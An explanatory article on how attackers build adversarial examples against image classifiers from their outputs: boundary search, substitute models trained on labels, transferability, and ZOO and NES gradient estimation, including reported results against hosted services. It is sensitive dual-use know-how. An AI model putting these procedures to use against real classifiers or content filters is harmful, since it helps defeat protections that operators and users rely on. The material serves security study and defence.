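# How an image classifier's answers are used to build adversarial examples against it

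## What a classifier returns and what an attacker can read from it

An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that an image classifier gives it the wrong label. An image classifier is a program, today usually a deep neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) shows a typical pair of bagel photographs that look the same to a person, although a neural network labels the second one a piano. Researchers first reported the problem in 2013 and 2014. It also affects logistic regression and decision trees.

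How hard such an image is to make depends on what the attacker can see. With white-box access the attacker knows the model's structure and internal parameters. That is enough to compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises a score fastest. With black-box access the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside. The US standards institute NIST (2025) treats query access as a capability of its own: the attacker may submit inputs and receive labels or confidences, as any customer of a cloud service does. (NIST also has a gray-box category for cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the parameters.)

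A query is one image sent to the classifier and the answer it returns. The query budget is the largest number of queries the attacker may make while attacking one image. It is limited by fees, rate limits and the attacker's wish to stay unnoticed. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) counted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. Some of these make no queries. Instead, the attacker builds an adversarial example against a substitute model they own and relies on it to fool the target classifier too.

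### Images, scores and the margin

A classifier receives an image as a list of d numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. Photographs from ImageNet, a standard test collection with 1,000 classes, usually enter the classifier at 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 150,528. An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels, so the smallest step it can record on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255, or about 0.004.

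The perturbation is the difference between each pixel value in the altered image and the corresponding value in the original. Its ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and its ℓ2 distance is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two distances can differ greatly for the same perturbation. Changing each of the 150,528 values by 0.01 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.01 and an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9.

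For every class the classifier computes a score. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, treat the scores as probabilities that add up to 1; Li and colleagues warn that very often they are not probabilities. The label does not depend on this, because it is simply the class with the highest score. The quantity that matters to an attacker is the margin:

margin = (score of the best wrong class) − (score of the correct class)

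A classifier might give a photograph of a cat the scores cat 0.70, lynx 0.16, fox 0.09 and dog 0.05. The margin is the highest score for a wrong label minus the score for the correct label, which here is 0.16 − 0.70 = −0.54. A positive margin means the classifier gets the image wrong. Images with a margin of zero form the decision boundary, where the label changes.

That margin suits an untargeted attack, where the attacker wants any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong label, so the margin is the target's score minus the highest score among all the other classes. If the target is "dog", the cat photograph's margin is 0.05 − 0.70 = −0.65. Targeted attacks are harder because only the target label counts as success, whereas an untargeted attack on the same photograph would also succeed if the classifier returned "lynx".

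### Why many tiny changes add up

It is not obvious that changes too small to see should move a score at all. The usual explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and begins with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.001. The attacker raises each pixel value by 0.01 where its weight is positive and lowers it by 0.01 where the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score the same way. The score then moves by

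150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 1.5

In a two-class logistic model, lowering the logit by 1.5 takes a confidence of 70% down to about 34%, which flips the label. The ℓ∞ distance is still 0.01, meaning that no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. The total shift is large only because the small changes add up over many pixel values.

If the attacker picks the plus and minus signs by coin toss, a change of the same size typically moves the score by only about 0.004, because the contributions mostly cancel. That is about 388 times less, a factor equal to the square root of d. The attacker's only difficulty is therefore finding the right direction, which has to come from the classifier's answers.

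Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the direction worst for the model raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%, though people could still read the digits. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a deep network, gave an ImageNet photograph by shifting its pixels by about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

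It is less clear whether linearity explains the weakness of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced a network's exact behaviour along straight lines between images and found significantly more non-linearity in the adversarial direction than in random ones, the opposite of what the explanation assumes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that linear classifiers do not always suffer from the problem. The arithmetic above agrees, since an image whose score leads by 15 instead of 1.5 would need a change of 0.1 in every value, which people would probably notice. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition that a small perturbation suffices when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector.

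An attacker doesn't need to settle this dispute. The attacks rely on the boundary being close in some direction and fairly flat when seen from nearby, and there is better evidence for this. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that when the boundary curves little, a random direction reaches it only at about √d times the shortest distance, or roughly 400 times for ImageNet. If the attacker can search for the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor falls to √(d/m), so a subspace with one hundredth of the dimensions lowers it to 10. They checked the subspace formula on four combinations of network and dataset, using 1,000 images for each and subspaces down to a hundredth of d. The measured distances averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted ones. For a single random direction, the theory gives the same scaling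 with looser constants.

### Two forms of the attacker's problem

Attackers pose their problem in one of two ways. In the fixed-distance form, they choose a limit ε and look for any image within ε of the original that has a positive margin. For example, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) allow an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05, about 13 of the 255 steps in an image file, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*. In the nearest-image form, which Chen and colleagues use, attackers set no limit and look for the misclassified image closest to the original.

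The choice affects how a search runs and how its results are reported. A fixed-distance attack typically starts at the original image and increases the margin. It either succeeds or fails, so authors report a success rate and a number of queries. A nearest-image attack can start from an image that is already misclassified, at any distance from the original, and bring it closer. It then has a misclassified image at every step, so authors report the median distance after a given number of queries. The second kind of result is easy to convert into the first. Chen and colleagues, for example, also choose a distance threshold and count every image below it as a success.

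An image can be "misclassified" in the attacker's sense even when the classifier has labeled it correctly. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) counts an image as adversarial if it meets the attacker's criterion, whether or not the classifier has made a mistake. Suppose an attacker wants a cat photograph to be labeled "dog". A photograph of a dog that the classifier labels "dog" is already on the desired side of the boundary, so the attack can start from it. The classifier makes a mistake only later, once the attacker has moved the image so close to the cat photograph that a person sees a cat. In an untargeted attack, any label other than the original will do, so Brendel and colleagues start from random noise and draw again if the noise gets the original label.

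### From all scores to a single label

Real services differ in how much they return. Suya and colleagues sort the answers into three grades, and Ilyas and colleagues divide them more finely. Together they give five grades, ranging from most to least informative. The table shows the cat photograph before and after a slight alteration that changes its scores to cat 0.68, lynx 0.17, fox 0.11 and dog 0.04.

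| Answer | Before | After | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | cat 0.70, lynx 0.16, fox 0.09, dog 0.05 | cat 0.68, lynx 0.17, fox 0.11, dog 0.04 | The exact change in the margin, for any goal |
| Top two scores | cat 0.70, lynx 0.16 | cat 0.68, lynx 0.17 | The untargeted margin rose from −0.54 to −0.51; nothing about fox or dog |
| Top score | cat 0.70 | cat 0.68 | Confidence in "cat" fell; the runner-up is unknown |
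| Ranked labels | cat, lynx, fox, dog | cat, lynx, fox, dog | Nothing, until two classes change places |
| One label | cat | cat | Nothing, until the label itself changes |

An attacker can realistically get complete scores when the classifier has few classes. Ilyas and colleagues describe Clarifai's filter for indecent images as having two, so the probability of one class determines the other. Complete scores are also realistic when the attacker runs the model on their own hardware, with the parameters locked in an encrypted enclave. Large commercial classifiers tend to return only the top few scores. Google Cloud Vision chooses from tens of thousands of labels and returns confidence values for a handful, which do not add up to 1. In 2018, Google Photos attached labels without scores. A face-recognition tool may return only "match" or "no match".

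A short list of scores especially hampers targeted attacks. In the second row of the table, an attacker who wants "dog" cannot see that the alteration lowered the dog score, because "dog" is not on the list. Ilyas and colleagues avoid this by starting from an image of the target class and keeping that class on the list while they blend in the original image. When the classifier returns only ranked labels, they replace the missing score with k minus the target's rank in a list of k labels. A target in third place out of five scores 2. This score changes only by whole numbers, so most slight alterations don't affect it.

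An attacker can always ignore extra information in a classifier's answer, so more information should never make an attack worse. Published attacks do not yet meet this standard. Suya and colleagues found only one attack designed for classifiers that return just their top few scores, although they consider this the most likely setting for deployed services. They built a second by adapting Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps the helpful ones, and ran both as targeted attacks with only the top score visible and a limit of 100,000 queries. Their attack clearly beat the older one but mostly lost to SignFlip, which uses only the label. The losing attacks had strictly more information than SignFlip, so the shortfall must come from their algorithms.

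Most research covers the two ends of the table. Score-based attacks, such as NES, which estimates the gradient from small random changes, assume the classifier returns numerical scores. Label-only attacks (also called decision-based or hard-label) use only the label, the output in the last row, which at first seems to give an attacker nothing useful.

### What one label is worth

Suppose the original photograph lies 1 unit of ℓ2 distance from the nearest point of the boundary. Every image less than 1 unit away then gets the same label, so querying those images gives the attacker no information about which direction to move. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le and colleagues, 2018) describes the label as turning the attacker's objective into a step function, flat except for a jump at the boundary. A method that subtracts the answers before and after a small change therefore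 gets zero. Longer steps in random directions help little because of the factor of √d.

On the boundary itself, the margin is zero, so even a tiny step decides the label. If the boundary is locally flat, about half of all small random steps land on the misclassified side. Brendel and colleagues use that 50% to check that their steps are short enough. Because the two outcomes are equally likely, each answer gives the attacker one bit of information, which is whether the step went with the gradient of the margin or against it. One bit narrows down the gradient's direction very little in 150,528 dimensions, but the attacker can collect many bits by testing more steps.

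The image has to be very near the boundary, however, because in so many dimensions almost every random step runs nearly parallel to it. Chen and colleagues derive an upper limit on how often a random step crosses the boundary when it starts slightly to one side. For an ImageNet image whose distance from the boundary is a hundredth of the step's length, the limit is fewer than 3 steps in 10,000, so nearly every query is wasted. When the distance is a thousandth of the step's length, roughly a third of the steps cross.

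### Finding the boundary by halving

An attacker can get that close to the decision boundary with few queries, by running a binary search along the straight line between the original image and any image the classifier already labels as the attacker wants. Suppose the two images are 40 units apart in ℓ2 distance, a typical difference of 26 out of 255 levels per pixel value. Distances of this order are normal early in an attack. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet tests of the Boundary Attack, a random walk that uses only labels, the median distance from the original was still 37 units after 1,000 queries in untargeted attacks and 87 in targeted ones.

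The attacker blends the two images half and half and sends the result. If the label shows that the blend is still misclassified, the line crosses the boundary somewhere in the half nearer the original; if the blend has the original's label, the crossing is in the other half. The attacker keeps that half and repeats. With a crossing 13.7 units from the original, the search goes like this:

- 20 units: misclassified, so the crossing is between 0 and 20.
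- 10 units: original label, so between 10 and 20.
- 15 units: misclassified, so between 10 and 15.
- 12.5 units: original label, so between 12.5 and 15.

Each query halves the interval, so after 12 queries its width is 40/2¹², or about 0.01. The attacker then keeps the endpoint on the misclassified side, so that the resulting image is adversarial. Greater precision takes more queries, and the tolerance that Chen and colleagues set for ℓ2 attacks requires 26 for an ImageNet image.

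The search is certain to find a crossing, because the two ends of every interval it keeps have different outcomes. But if the line enters the misclassified region more than once, halving can settle on a crossing that isn't the nearest to the original. Cheng and colleagues use a more careful procedure, which also works when the attacker has a direction but no misclassified image at the end of it. They step outwards from the original at equal intervals until the label changes, then halve within the last interval. With steps of 1 unit, the crossing at 13.7 takes 14 queries to bracket and 7 more to locate to within 0.01, compared with 12 in total for plain halving. The procedure can miss a misclassified stretch only if it is narrower than one step.

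Either way, the result is the distance to the boundary along one line. The boundary may be much closer to the original image in another direction, and 13.7 units is still a very visible change.

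## Training a copy of the classifier from its labels

An attacker cannot tell from a label which direction leads to a nearby part of the boundary, but they can compute the gradient of a model of their own. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used a classifier's labels to train a substitute model, built adversarial examples against the substitute with white-box methods, and then sent these examples to the classifier. They present this as the first practical attack on a remotely hosted deep network by someone who knows neither its parameters nor its training data.

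### Choosing which images to send

An attacker can't have every possible image labeled. Even the small grey pictures in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with 256 levels each. Random noise doesn't work either. Papernot and colleagues tried it and their substitutes failed to learn, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. Instead they start from a few real images and use the substitute itself to generate the rest:

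1. Collect a small set of suitable images, for example ten of each digit.
2. Choose a type of network that suits the task.
3. Send each new image to the classifier and record the label.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on all the labeled images.
5. Make one new image from every image in the set, then go back to step 3.

In step 5, each image x yields

x + λ · sign(gradient of the substitute's score for the label the classifier gave x)

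The sign function keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient component, so every pixel value moves up or down by λ. In most of the experiments, λ was 0.1, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. The technique is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, after the Jacobian, the matrix that holds the gradients of all the scores.

For example, the classifier labels a four-pixel image, (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.40), as "3". If the substitute's gradient for "3" is (0.8, −0.3, 0.1, −0.6), the new image is (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.30). The substitute's score for "3" should be higher on the new image. If the classifier also returns "3", the two models agree on that image. If it returns "8", the attacker has found an error in the substitute, in a direction where its output changes quickly, and the next round of training can correct it.

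The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. The attacker sends each image once, so the number of queries equals the size of the set. To slow the growth, Papernot and colleagues double the set only three times and then add new versions of 400 randomly chosen images per round. Ten rounds then take 100 × 2³ + 400 × 7 = 3,600 queries.

They also reverse the sign of λ every few rounds, because repeated steps in one direction push pixel values out of the permitted range. In a test against a neural network, this raised the share of test images on which the two models agreed from 78% to 89% after nine rounds. Adding the limit of 400 lowered it to 83%, still better than the original method.

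### Why an example made for the copy fools the original

Once the substitute is ready, the attacker needs no more queries to build adversarial examples. Papernot and colleagues mostly used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the substitute's loss. The loss measures how badly the model does on the correct label. Li and colleagues explain that two common alternatives, BIM and PGD, repeat this step. PGD brings the image back within the permitted distance whenever a step takes it too far.

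The attack then depends on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. The two models' scores must respond to the same pixel changes, but their parameters can differ. Papernot and colleagues compared the gradient signs of the substitute and the classifier on 10,000 digits and found them strongly correlated, especially in the middle of the picture, where the digit is. The agreement grew as training went on, and substitutes with less agreement produced examples that transferred less well. Papernot and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition and don't prove it.

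The linear model from the previous section shows why partial agreement is enough. A perturbation with every sign right moved that model's score by 1.5, while random signs moved it by about 0.004. If the substitute gives the right sign for 60% of the pixel values and the wrong sign for 40%, regardless of how much each value matters, the perturbation moves the score by 20% of the maximum, or 0.3. That is about 78 times the effect of random signs, but the attacker would need a perturbation five times as large to move the score by 1.5.

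*Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) lists three factors from earlier work by Demontis and colleagues. One is gradient alignment. Another is the size of the target's gradients, since a classifier whose scores react strongly to small changes is easier to fool. The third is the variance of the loss landscape, the surface the attacker searches for an adversarial example.

Transfer rates differ widely between kinds of model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained pairs of models on separate sets of digits. More than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models, but as few as 49% transferred between some pairs of deep networks. In a second experiment, with slightly smaller perturbations, a deep network misclassified at most 38% of the examples in any batch, while a decision tree misclassified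 47% to 89%, depending on the batch.

### Why a chosen label is harder to transfer

Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label the cat photograph from the previous section as "dog". Its dog score was 0.05. The attacker alters the photograph until the substitute labels it "dog". Because the substitute's gradients only partly match the classifier's, the same alteration has a weaker effect on the classifier, which might return cat 0.30, lynx 0.34, fox 0.12 and dog 0.24. This succeeds as an untargeted attack, since "cat" no longer has the highest score, but fails as a targeted one, since "lynx" scores higher than "dog". A targeted attack needs a substitute that matches the classifier on how "dog" compares with every other class, not just on what makes the picture less like a cat.

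The wrong label an untargeted example receives depends heavily on the classifier. In the original experiments, Papernot and colleagues made untargeted examples with ε = 0.25, and a classifier labeled 89% of the altered 3s as 8s. With larger perturbations, most digits of every kind were labeled 4 or 8, so an attacker who needed the label "1" would seldom have got it from these images.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, tested untargeted and targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the single-step fast gradient sign method, examples from their own substitute succeeded in 64% of untargeted attacks but only 16% of targeted ones. With BIM, which takes repeated steps, both rates were 71%. With a substitute from the best earlier method they tested, BIM succeeded in 55% of untargeted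 attacks and 30% of targeted ones. Repeated steps can therefore close the gap if the substitute is good enough.

### The tests on hosted models

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on three commercial services that trained models for customers. They uploaded the MNIST training images to each service, which used them to train a classifier whose parameters the researchers could not see.

MetaMind's service took 36 hours to train a deep network with a reported accuracy of 94.97%. One substitute started from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. After six doublings of their training sets, the substitutes were only 81% and 67% accurate. Even so, at ε = 0.3, MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. The trackpad result matters more because it shows that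 the attacker doesn't need images from the same collection as the training data.

For Amazon and Google, the researchers started with 100 test images and trained two kinds of substitute. Amazon's service could return probabilities, but the researchers discarded them and used only the labels. The table gives the share of 10,000 adversarial examples that each hosted model misclassified, again at ε = 0.3.

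| Queries | Amazon, neural network substitute | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with limited growth and alternating steps | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

These rates are high for several reasons that may not hold elsewhere. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, and adversarial examples transfer most easily between models of that type. Both models misclassified about 8% of the unaltered test images. The perturbation was also large. An ε of 0.3 is about 76 of the 255 steps in an image file, six times the limit of 0.05 that Ilyas and colleagues allowed for photographs. People can still read a black-and-white digit after such a change.

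The researchers also attacked classifiers they had trained themselves. One recognised 43 kinds of German traffic sign and misclassified 64% to 69% of the adversarial examples at the same ε. The substitutes' training sets started with 500 or 1,000 images. Doubling a set of 1,000 six times produces 64,000 images, more than the 35,000 used to train the classifier. The least accurate of the three substitutes produced examples that transferred at least as well as the others'.

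Another test used a digit classifier that had undergone adversarial training, which means adding adversarial examples to the training data. With training perturbations of 0.15, a white-box attack at ε = 0.4 fooled the classifier 43% of the time, but examples from a substitute succeeded 71% of the time. The training had made the classifier's own gradient less useful to an attacker without moving the decision boundary far enough away, which is called gradient masking. The substitute had no such training, so its gradient still pointed toward inputs that the classifier would get wrong. Raising the training perturbations to 0.3 reduced the substitute's success rate to 10%.

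### Does it work on photographs?

Brendel and colleagues objected that although the method works well when images of the same class look much alike, as in MNIST, nobody had shown that it works on more varied datasets such as CIFAR or ImageNet. The results on traffic signs don't address this objection, because signs of one kind are made to look the same. A hundred handwritten digits cover most of the ways people write them, while a hundred photographs of dogs cover very few of the ways a dog can look. Shifting the photographs' pixel values by 0.1 doesn't produce a new pose or background.

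Later tests support the objection. Shi and colleagues reran the 2016 method on CIFAR-10 with 150,000 queries and a perturbation limit of 8/255, about 0.03. It succeeded in at most 11% of untargeted attacks and 3% of targeted ones. The exact figures should be read with some caution, because the perturbation was about a tenth the size of the one used on MNIST and Shi and colleagues were comparing the method with their own. But their own substitute reached 71% under the same limit, so small perturbations alone can't explain the failure.

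Their improvement came mostly from better images. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to produce 200,000 images from prompts such as "a photo of a" followed by the class name. After training on these, and before any queries to the classifier, the substitute was 80.6% accurate. Using 200,000 queries raised its accuracy only to 87.9%, compared with 93% for the classifier. Most of what the substitute learned about CIFAR-10 therefore came from the generated images and the list of classes.

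Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (*Attackers Can Do Better*, 2025) studied the choice of images more systematically, also on CIFAR-10 and using only labels. Their best substitutes started from networks already trained on ImageNet. With 1,000 queries, one such substitute agreed with the classifier on 82% of test images if the attacker had the original training images, 71% with similar photographs and 66% with generated ones. Selecting the most useful generated images to send raised agreement to 79% with 10,000 queries. Earlier methods that used only artificial images and labels had typically needed between one and twenty million queries. Oliynyk and colleagues also tried adding adversarial examples made on the substitute to the queries, which is similar to Papernot and colleagues' step 5. With generated images, this changed agreement by between −3.8 and +3.0 percentage points.

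Many of those methods, such as MAZE and DFME, train a generator, a second network that makes images for the classifier to label (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025). Training the generator properly would require the classifier's gradient, which attackers don't have, so they use the substitute's gradient instead. According to *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), the generated images also drift during the attack, which makes the substitute's performance unstable. Unrelated real images also work poorly. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that substitutes for a medical image classifier reached only about 35% to 40% accuracy when the attackers used images from different fields, compared with 86% for the classifier.

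### A good copy can still produce poor adversarial examples

Adversarial examples may not transfer even when the substitute and the classifier agree on ordinary images. Oliynyk and colleagues also tested their substitutes with DeepFool, a white-box method that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Only 0% to 16% of the resulting examples fooled the classifier. They suspect the perturbations were too small. This fits the arithmetic above, because a change that barely crosses the substitute's boundary has no margin to make up for imperfectly aligned gradients.

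When they trained substitutes on the original images, using the same architecture as the classifier, the substitutes reproduced 95% to 98% of its correct answers but only 21% to 51% of its mistakes. A substitute can thus learn the task without learning where this particular classifier goes wrong. Shi and colleagues also saw success rates rise during the first five passes through the generated images and then gradually fall, even as the substitute became more accurate, so they advise attackers to stop training early.

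Attackers could avoid the mismatch by recovering the classifier's exact parameters, but so far this is feasible only for very small networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used labels alone to extract digit and clothing classifiers with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, and over 98% of their copies' labels matched the originals'. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that one necessary step can become exponentially harder as networks get deeper.

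Published transfer rates are hard to compare. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure transferability and that larger perturbations usually give higher scores. Perturbation size may affect the result more than the quality of the copy does. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that most studies train the substitute and the target on the same dataset, which a real attacker could rarely do. They instead trained simple substitutes on photographs collected from the web, without querying the target. Their perturbations lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by only about 11 to 21 percentage points on average.

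### Paying once or paying for every image

The attacker queries the classifier once to train a substitute and can then use the substitute on any number of images. Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute with 800 queries and used it to make 10,000 adversarial examples, which works out to 0.08 queries per image. A direct attack that used 1,000 queries per image would need 10 million for the same set. Even a substitute that takes 150,000 queries to train, like Shi and colleagues', requires fewer queries than that direct attack once the attacker has more than 150 images to alter.

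For a single image, training a substitute is usually less efficient than attacking the classifier directly, and the attacker must also find suitable pictures and train a network. An adversarial example built on the substitute may not fool the original classifier. If it fails, the attacker can try a larger perturbation or train another substitute, whereas a direct attack can use each new answer to improve the same image. Suya and colleagues describe hybrid attacks that use a substitute to guide a direct search.

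## Estimating the gradient from confidence scores: the NES attack and Google Cloud Vision

An attacker who receives confidence scores doesn't need a substitute model, because the scores show how the classifier responds to small changes. If an alteration raises the score for "dog" from 0.050 to 0.052, the attacker has measured how steeply that score climbs in one direction. By combining many such measurements, the attacker can estimate the gradient and use it in white-box methods such as PGD. The estimate comes from the classifier under attack, so the adversarial example doesn't have to transfer from another model. But the attacker needs new queries for every image, and early attacks of this kind took hundreds of thousands of queries for one photograph.

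### One pixel value at a time

The obvious way to measure a gradient is to change one pixel value at a time. The attacker sends the image twice, once with the original value raised by a small amount h and once with it lowered by h. The difference between the two scores, divided by 2h, is the slope for that pixel value. If h is 0.0001 and the dog score is 0.05003 after the increase and 0.04999 after the decrease, the slope is 0.00004 / 0.0002 = 0.2. This calculation is called a finite difference, and repeating it for every pixel value gives the whole gradient.

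Most of the experiments below attack Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 268,203. Estimating one gradient therefore takes 536,406 queries, and an attack can need hundreds of gradients.

*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) made finite differences workable by never computing a full gradient. (The name stands for zeroth order optimization, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.) The attack picks 128 pixel values at random, measures the slope for each, changes those values and then picks another 128. It looks for the nearest misclassified image by minimising the squared ℓ2 distance plus a penalty that reaches zero once the attack succeeds. The penalty compares the logarithms of the scores because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all its confidence. If the target's score rises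 from 0.000006 to 0.00006, the difference between the scores hardly changes, but the logarithm of the target's score rises by 2.3.

For large photographs, the attack also reduces the number of unknowns. It first searches for a perturbation of only 32 × 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, and enlarges it to cover the image. If that isn't enough, it moves on to 64 × 64 and then 128 × 128 pixels, concentrating on the regions where the earlier changes were largest.

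With the smallest of these grids and up to 384,000 queries per image, ZOO succeeded in 88.9% of untargeted attacks on 150 ImageNet photographs. The average ℓ2 distance was 1.20, about three times that of a white-box attack. The bagel labeled a piano, which Li and colleagues reproduce, comes from the same work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose it because their untargeted attack had failed on it. The starting score for "grand piano" was 0.0006%. The targeted attack first succeeded after about 3.9 million queries, and it failed without the gradual enlargement.

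Direct measurement already worked much better than substitutes. On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded in 96.8% of targeted attacks, while the better of two substitute attacks succeeded in 11.5%, even though the substitute had the same architecture as the classifier.

### Random directions in pairs

Ilyas and colleagues change every pixel value at once. They adapted natural evolution strategies (NES), a general optimization method that tries random variations on the current solution and moves towards those that do well. In mathematical terms, NES raises the average score in a small cloud of random noise around the image, and the gradient of that average can be estimated from score values alone. For a targeted attack, one estimate works like this:

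1. Draw a random direction u, with one number for each pixel value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Send two images, x + σu and x − σu, where σ is a small constant.
3. Subtract the target's second score from its first and divide by 2σ, which gives the slope along u.
4. Multiply u by this slope.
5. Do the same for n directions and take the average.

As a formula, with P for the target's score:

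gradient estimate = (1/n) × Σ [(P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)) / 2σ] × uᵢ

Suppose an image has only two pixel values and its score is 3x₁ − x₂, so that the gradient is (3, −1) everywhere. The attacker doesn't know this formula. They start at (0.5, 0.5), set σ to 0.1 and try the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1):

| Direction | Score at x + σu | Score at x − σu | Slope | Slope × direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
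| (1, 1) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 0.6 | 4 | (4, −4) |

The average of (2, 2) and (4, −4) is (3, −1), the exact gradient. It is exact because the two directions are perpendicular, have suitable lengths and cover both dimensions. The first direction alone would have given (2, 2), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel value. A step along (2, 2) still raises the score, because the score depends more on the first value.

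The pairs remove a large source of error. NES also works without mirrored images if each direction is multiplied by its score and divided by σ. But if the score is about 0.7 everywhere near the image, every direction gets a weight of about 0.7/σ, whether or not it raises the score, and the resulting error averages out only slowly. Subtracting the mirrored score cancels the 0.7 and leaves the part that depends on the direction.

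The attacker then takes a PGD step with this estimate:

new image = clip(x + η × sign(gradient estimate))

The clip keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Ilyas and colleagues use σ = 0.001, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, so a pixel value that starts at 0.40 can reach 0.45 in five steps and go no further. Their attack also uses momentum, so each step takes earlier estimates into account. An untargeted attack works the same way but lowers the score of the correct class.

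### How close the estimate is to the true gradient

Fifty random directions span a tiny part of Inception-v3's 268,203-dimensional input space. The usual measure of the estimate's quality is its cosine with the true gradient, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Take d perpendicular directions, oriented at random, and a gradient of length 1. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of the gradient's components along all d directions add up to 1. No direction is special, so each square is 1/d on average. An attacker who measures n of the directions recovers only those components, and their squares add up to about n/d. The estimate is the gradient's shadow on the n measured directions, and its cosine with the gradient equals the length of that shadow:

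cosine ≈ √(n/d)

For n = 50 and d = 268,203, the cosine is √(50/268,203), or about 0.014. The estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, at an angle of 89.2 degrees. (Ilyas and colleagues describe a population of 50 as 25 directions and their mirror images, which would lower the cosine to about 0.010, but their pseudocode draws n directions and sends 2n queries.) To reach a cosine of 0.5, the attacker would have to measure about 67,000 directions, a quarter of the number of dimensions.

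*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) derives the same average of n/d for the squared cosine. NES draws its directions independently, so they are not exactly perpendicular. A formula in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives an average of n/(d + n − 1) for independent directions of equal length. This differs from n/d by less than 0.02% here.

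### Why so poor an estimate still makes progress

An estimate at 89.2 degrees to the gradient still points slightly uphill. NES estimates point uphill as long as the score is roughly linear over the distance σ, because the attacker multiplies each direction by its slope, which reverses any direction that points downhill. Each direction then contributes its slope squared to the climb, which can't be negative.

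Using only the signs of the estimate weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. If all components of the gradient are about the same size, a cosine of 0.014 means that about 50.5% of the estimate's signs are right. Among 268,203 signs, that is about 2,900 more right than wrong. Random signs would typically produce an imbalance of about 500, equally likely to help or hurt.

A step with this estimate raises the score about 1.1% as much as a step with every sign right. On a linear score, about 92 of these estimated steps therefore match one perfect step. They use about 4,600 directions, whereas measuring every pixel value separately takes 268,203. However, the image moves further from the original, because most of each step is movement that doesn't raise the score, and the clip has to keep the image within ε.

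Over successive steps, the parts along the gradient add up, while the sideways parts are random and partly cancel. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, the combined estimate would use 5,000 directions and have a cosine of about 0.14 with the true gradient, ten times that of a single estimate.

The attacker doesn't need much more than that. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) tested how many signs have to be right for a single step of 0.05 to fool the classifier. They set a random 20% of the signs correctly and chose the rest by coin toss, so about 60% were right. More than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images were then misclassified. In the linear model used earlier, signs that are 60% right produce a fifth of the largest possible change in the score, and roughly that much was enough for most of these photographs.

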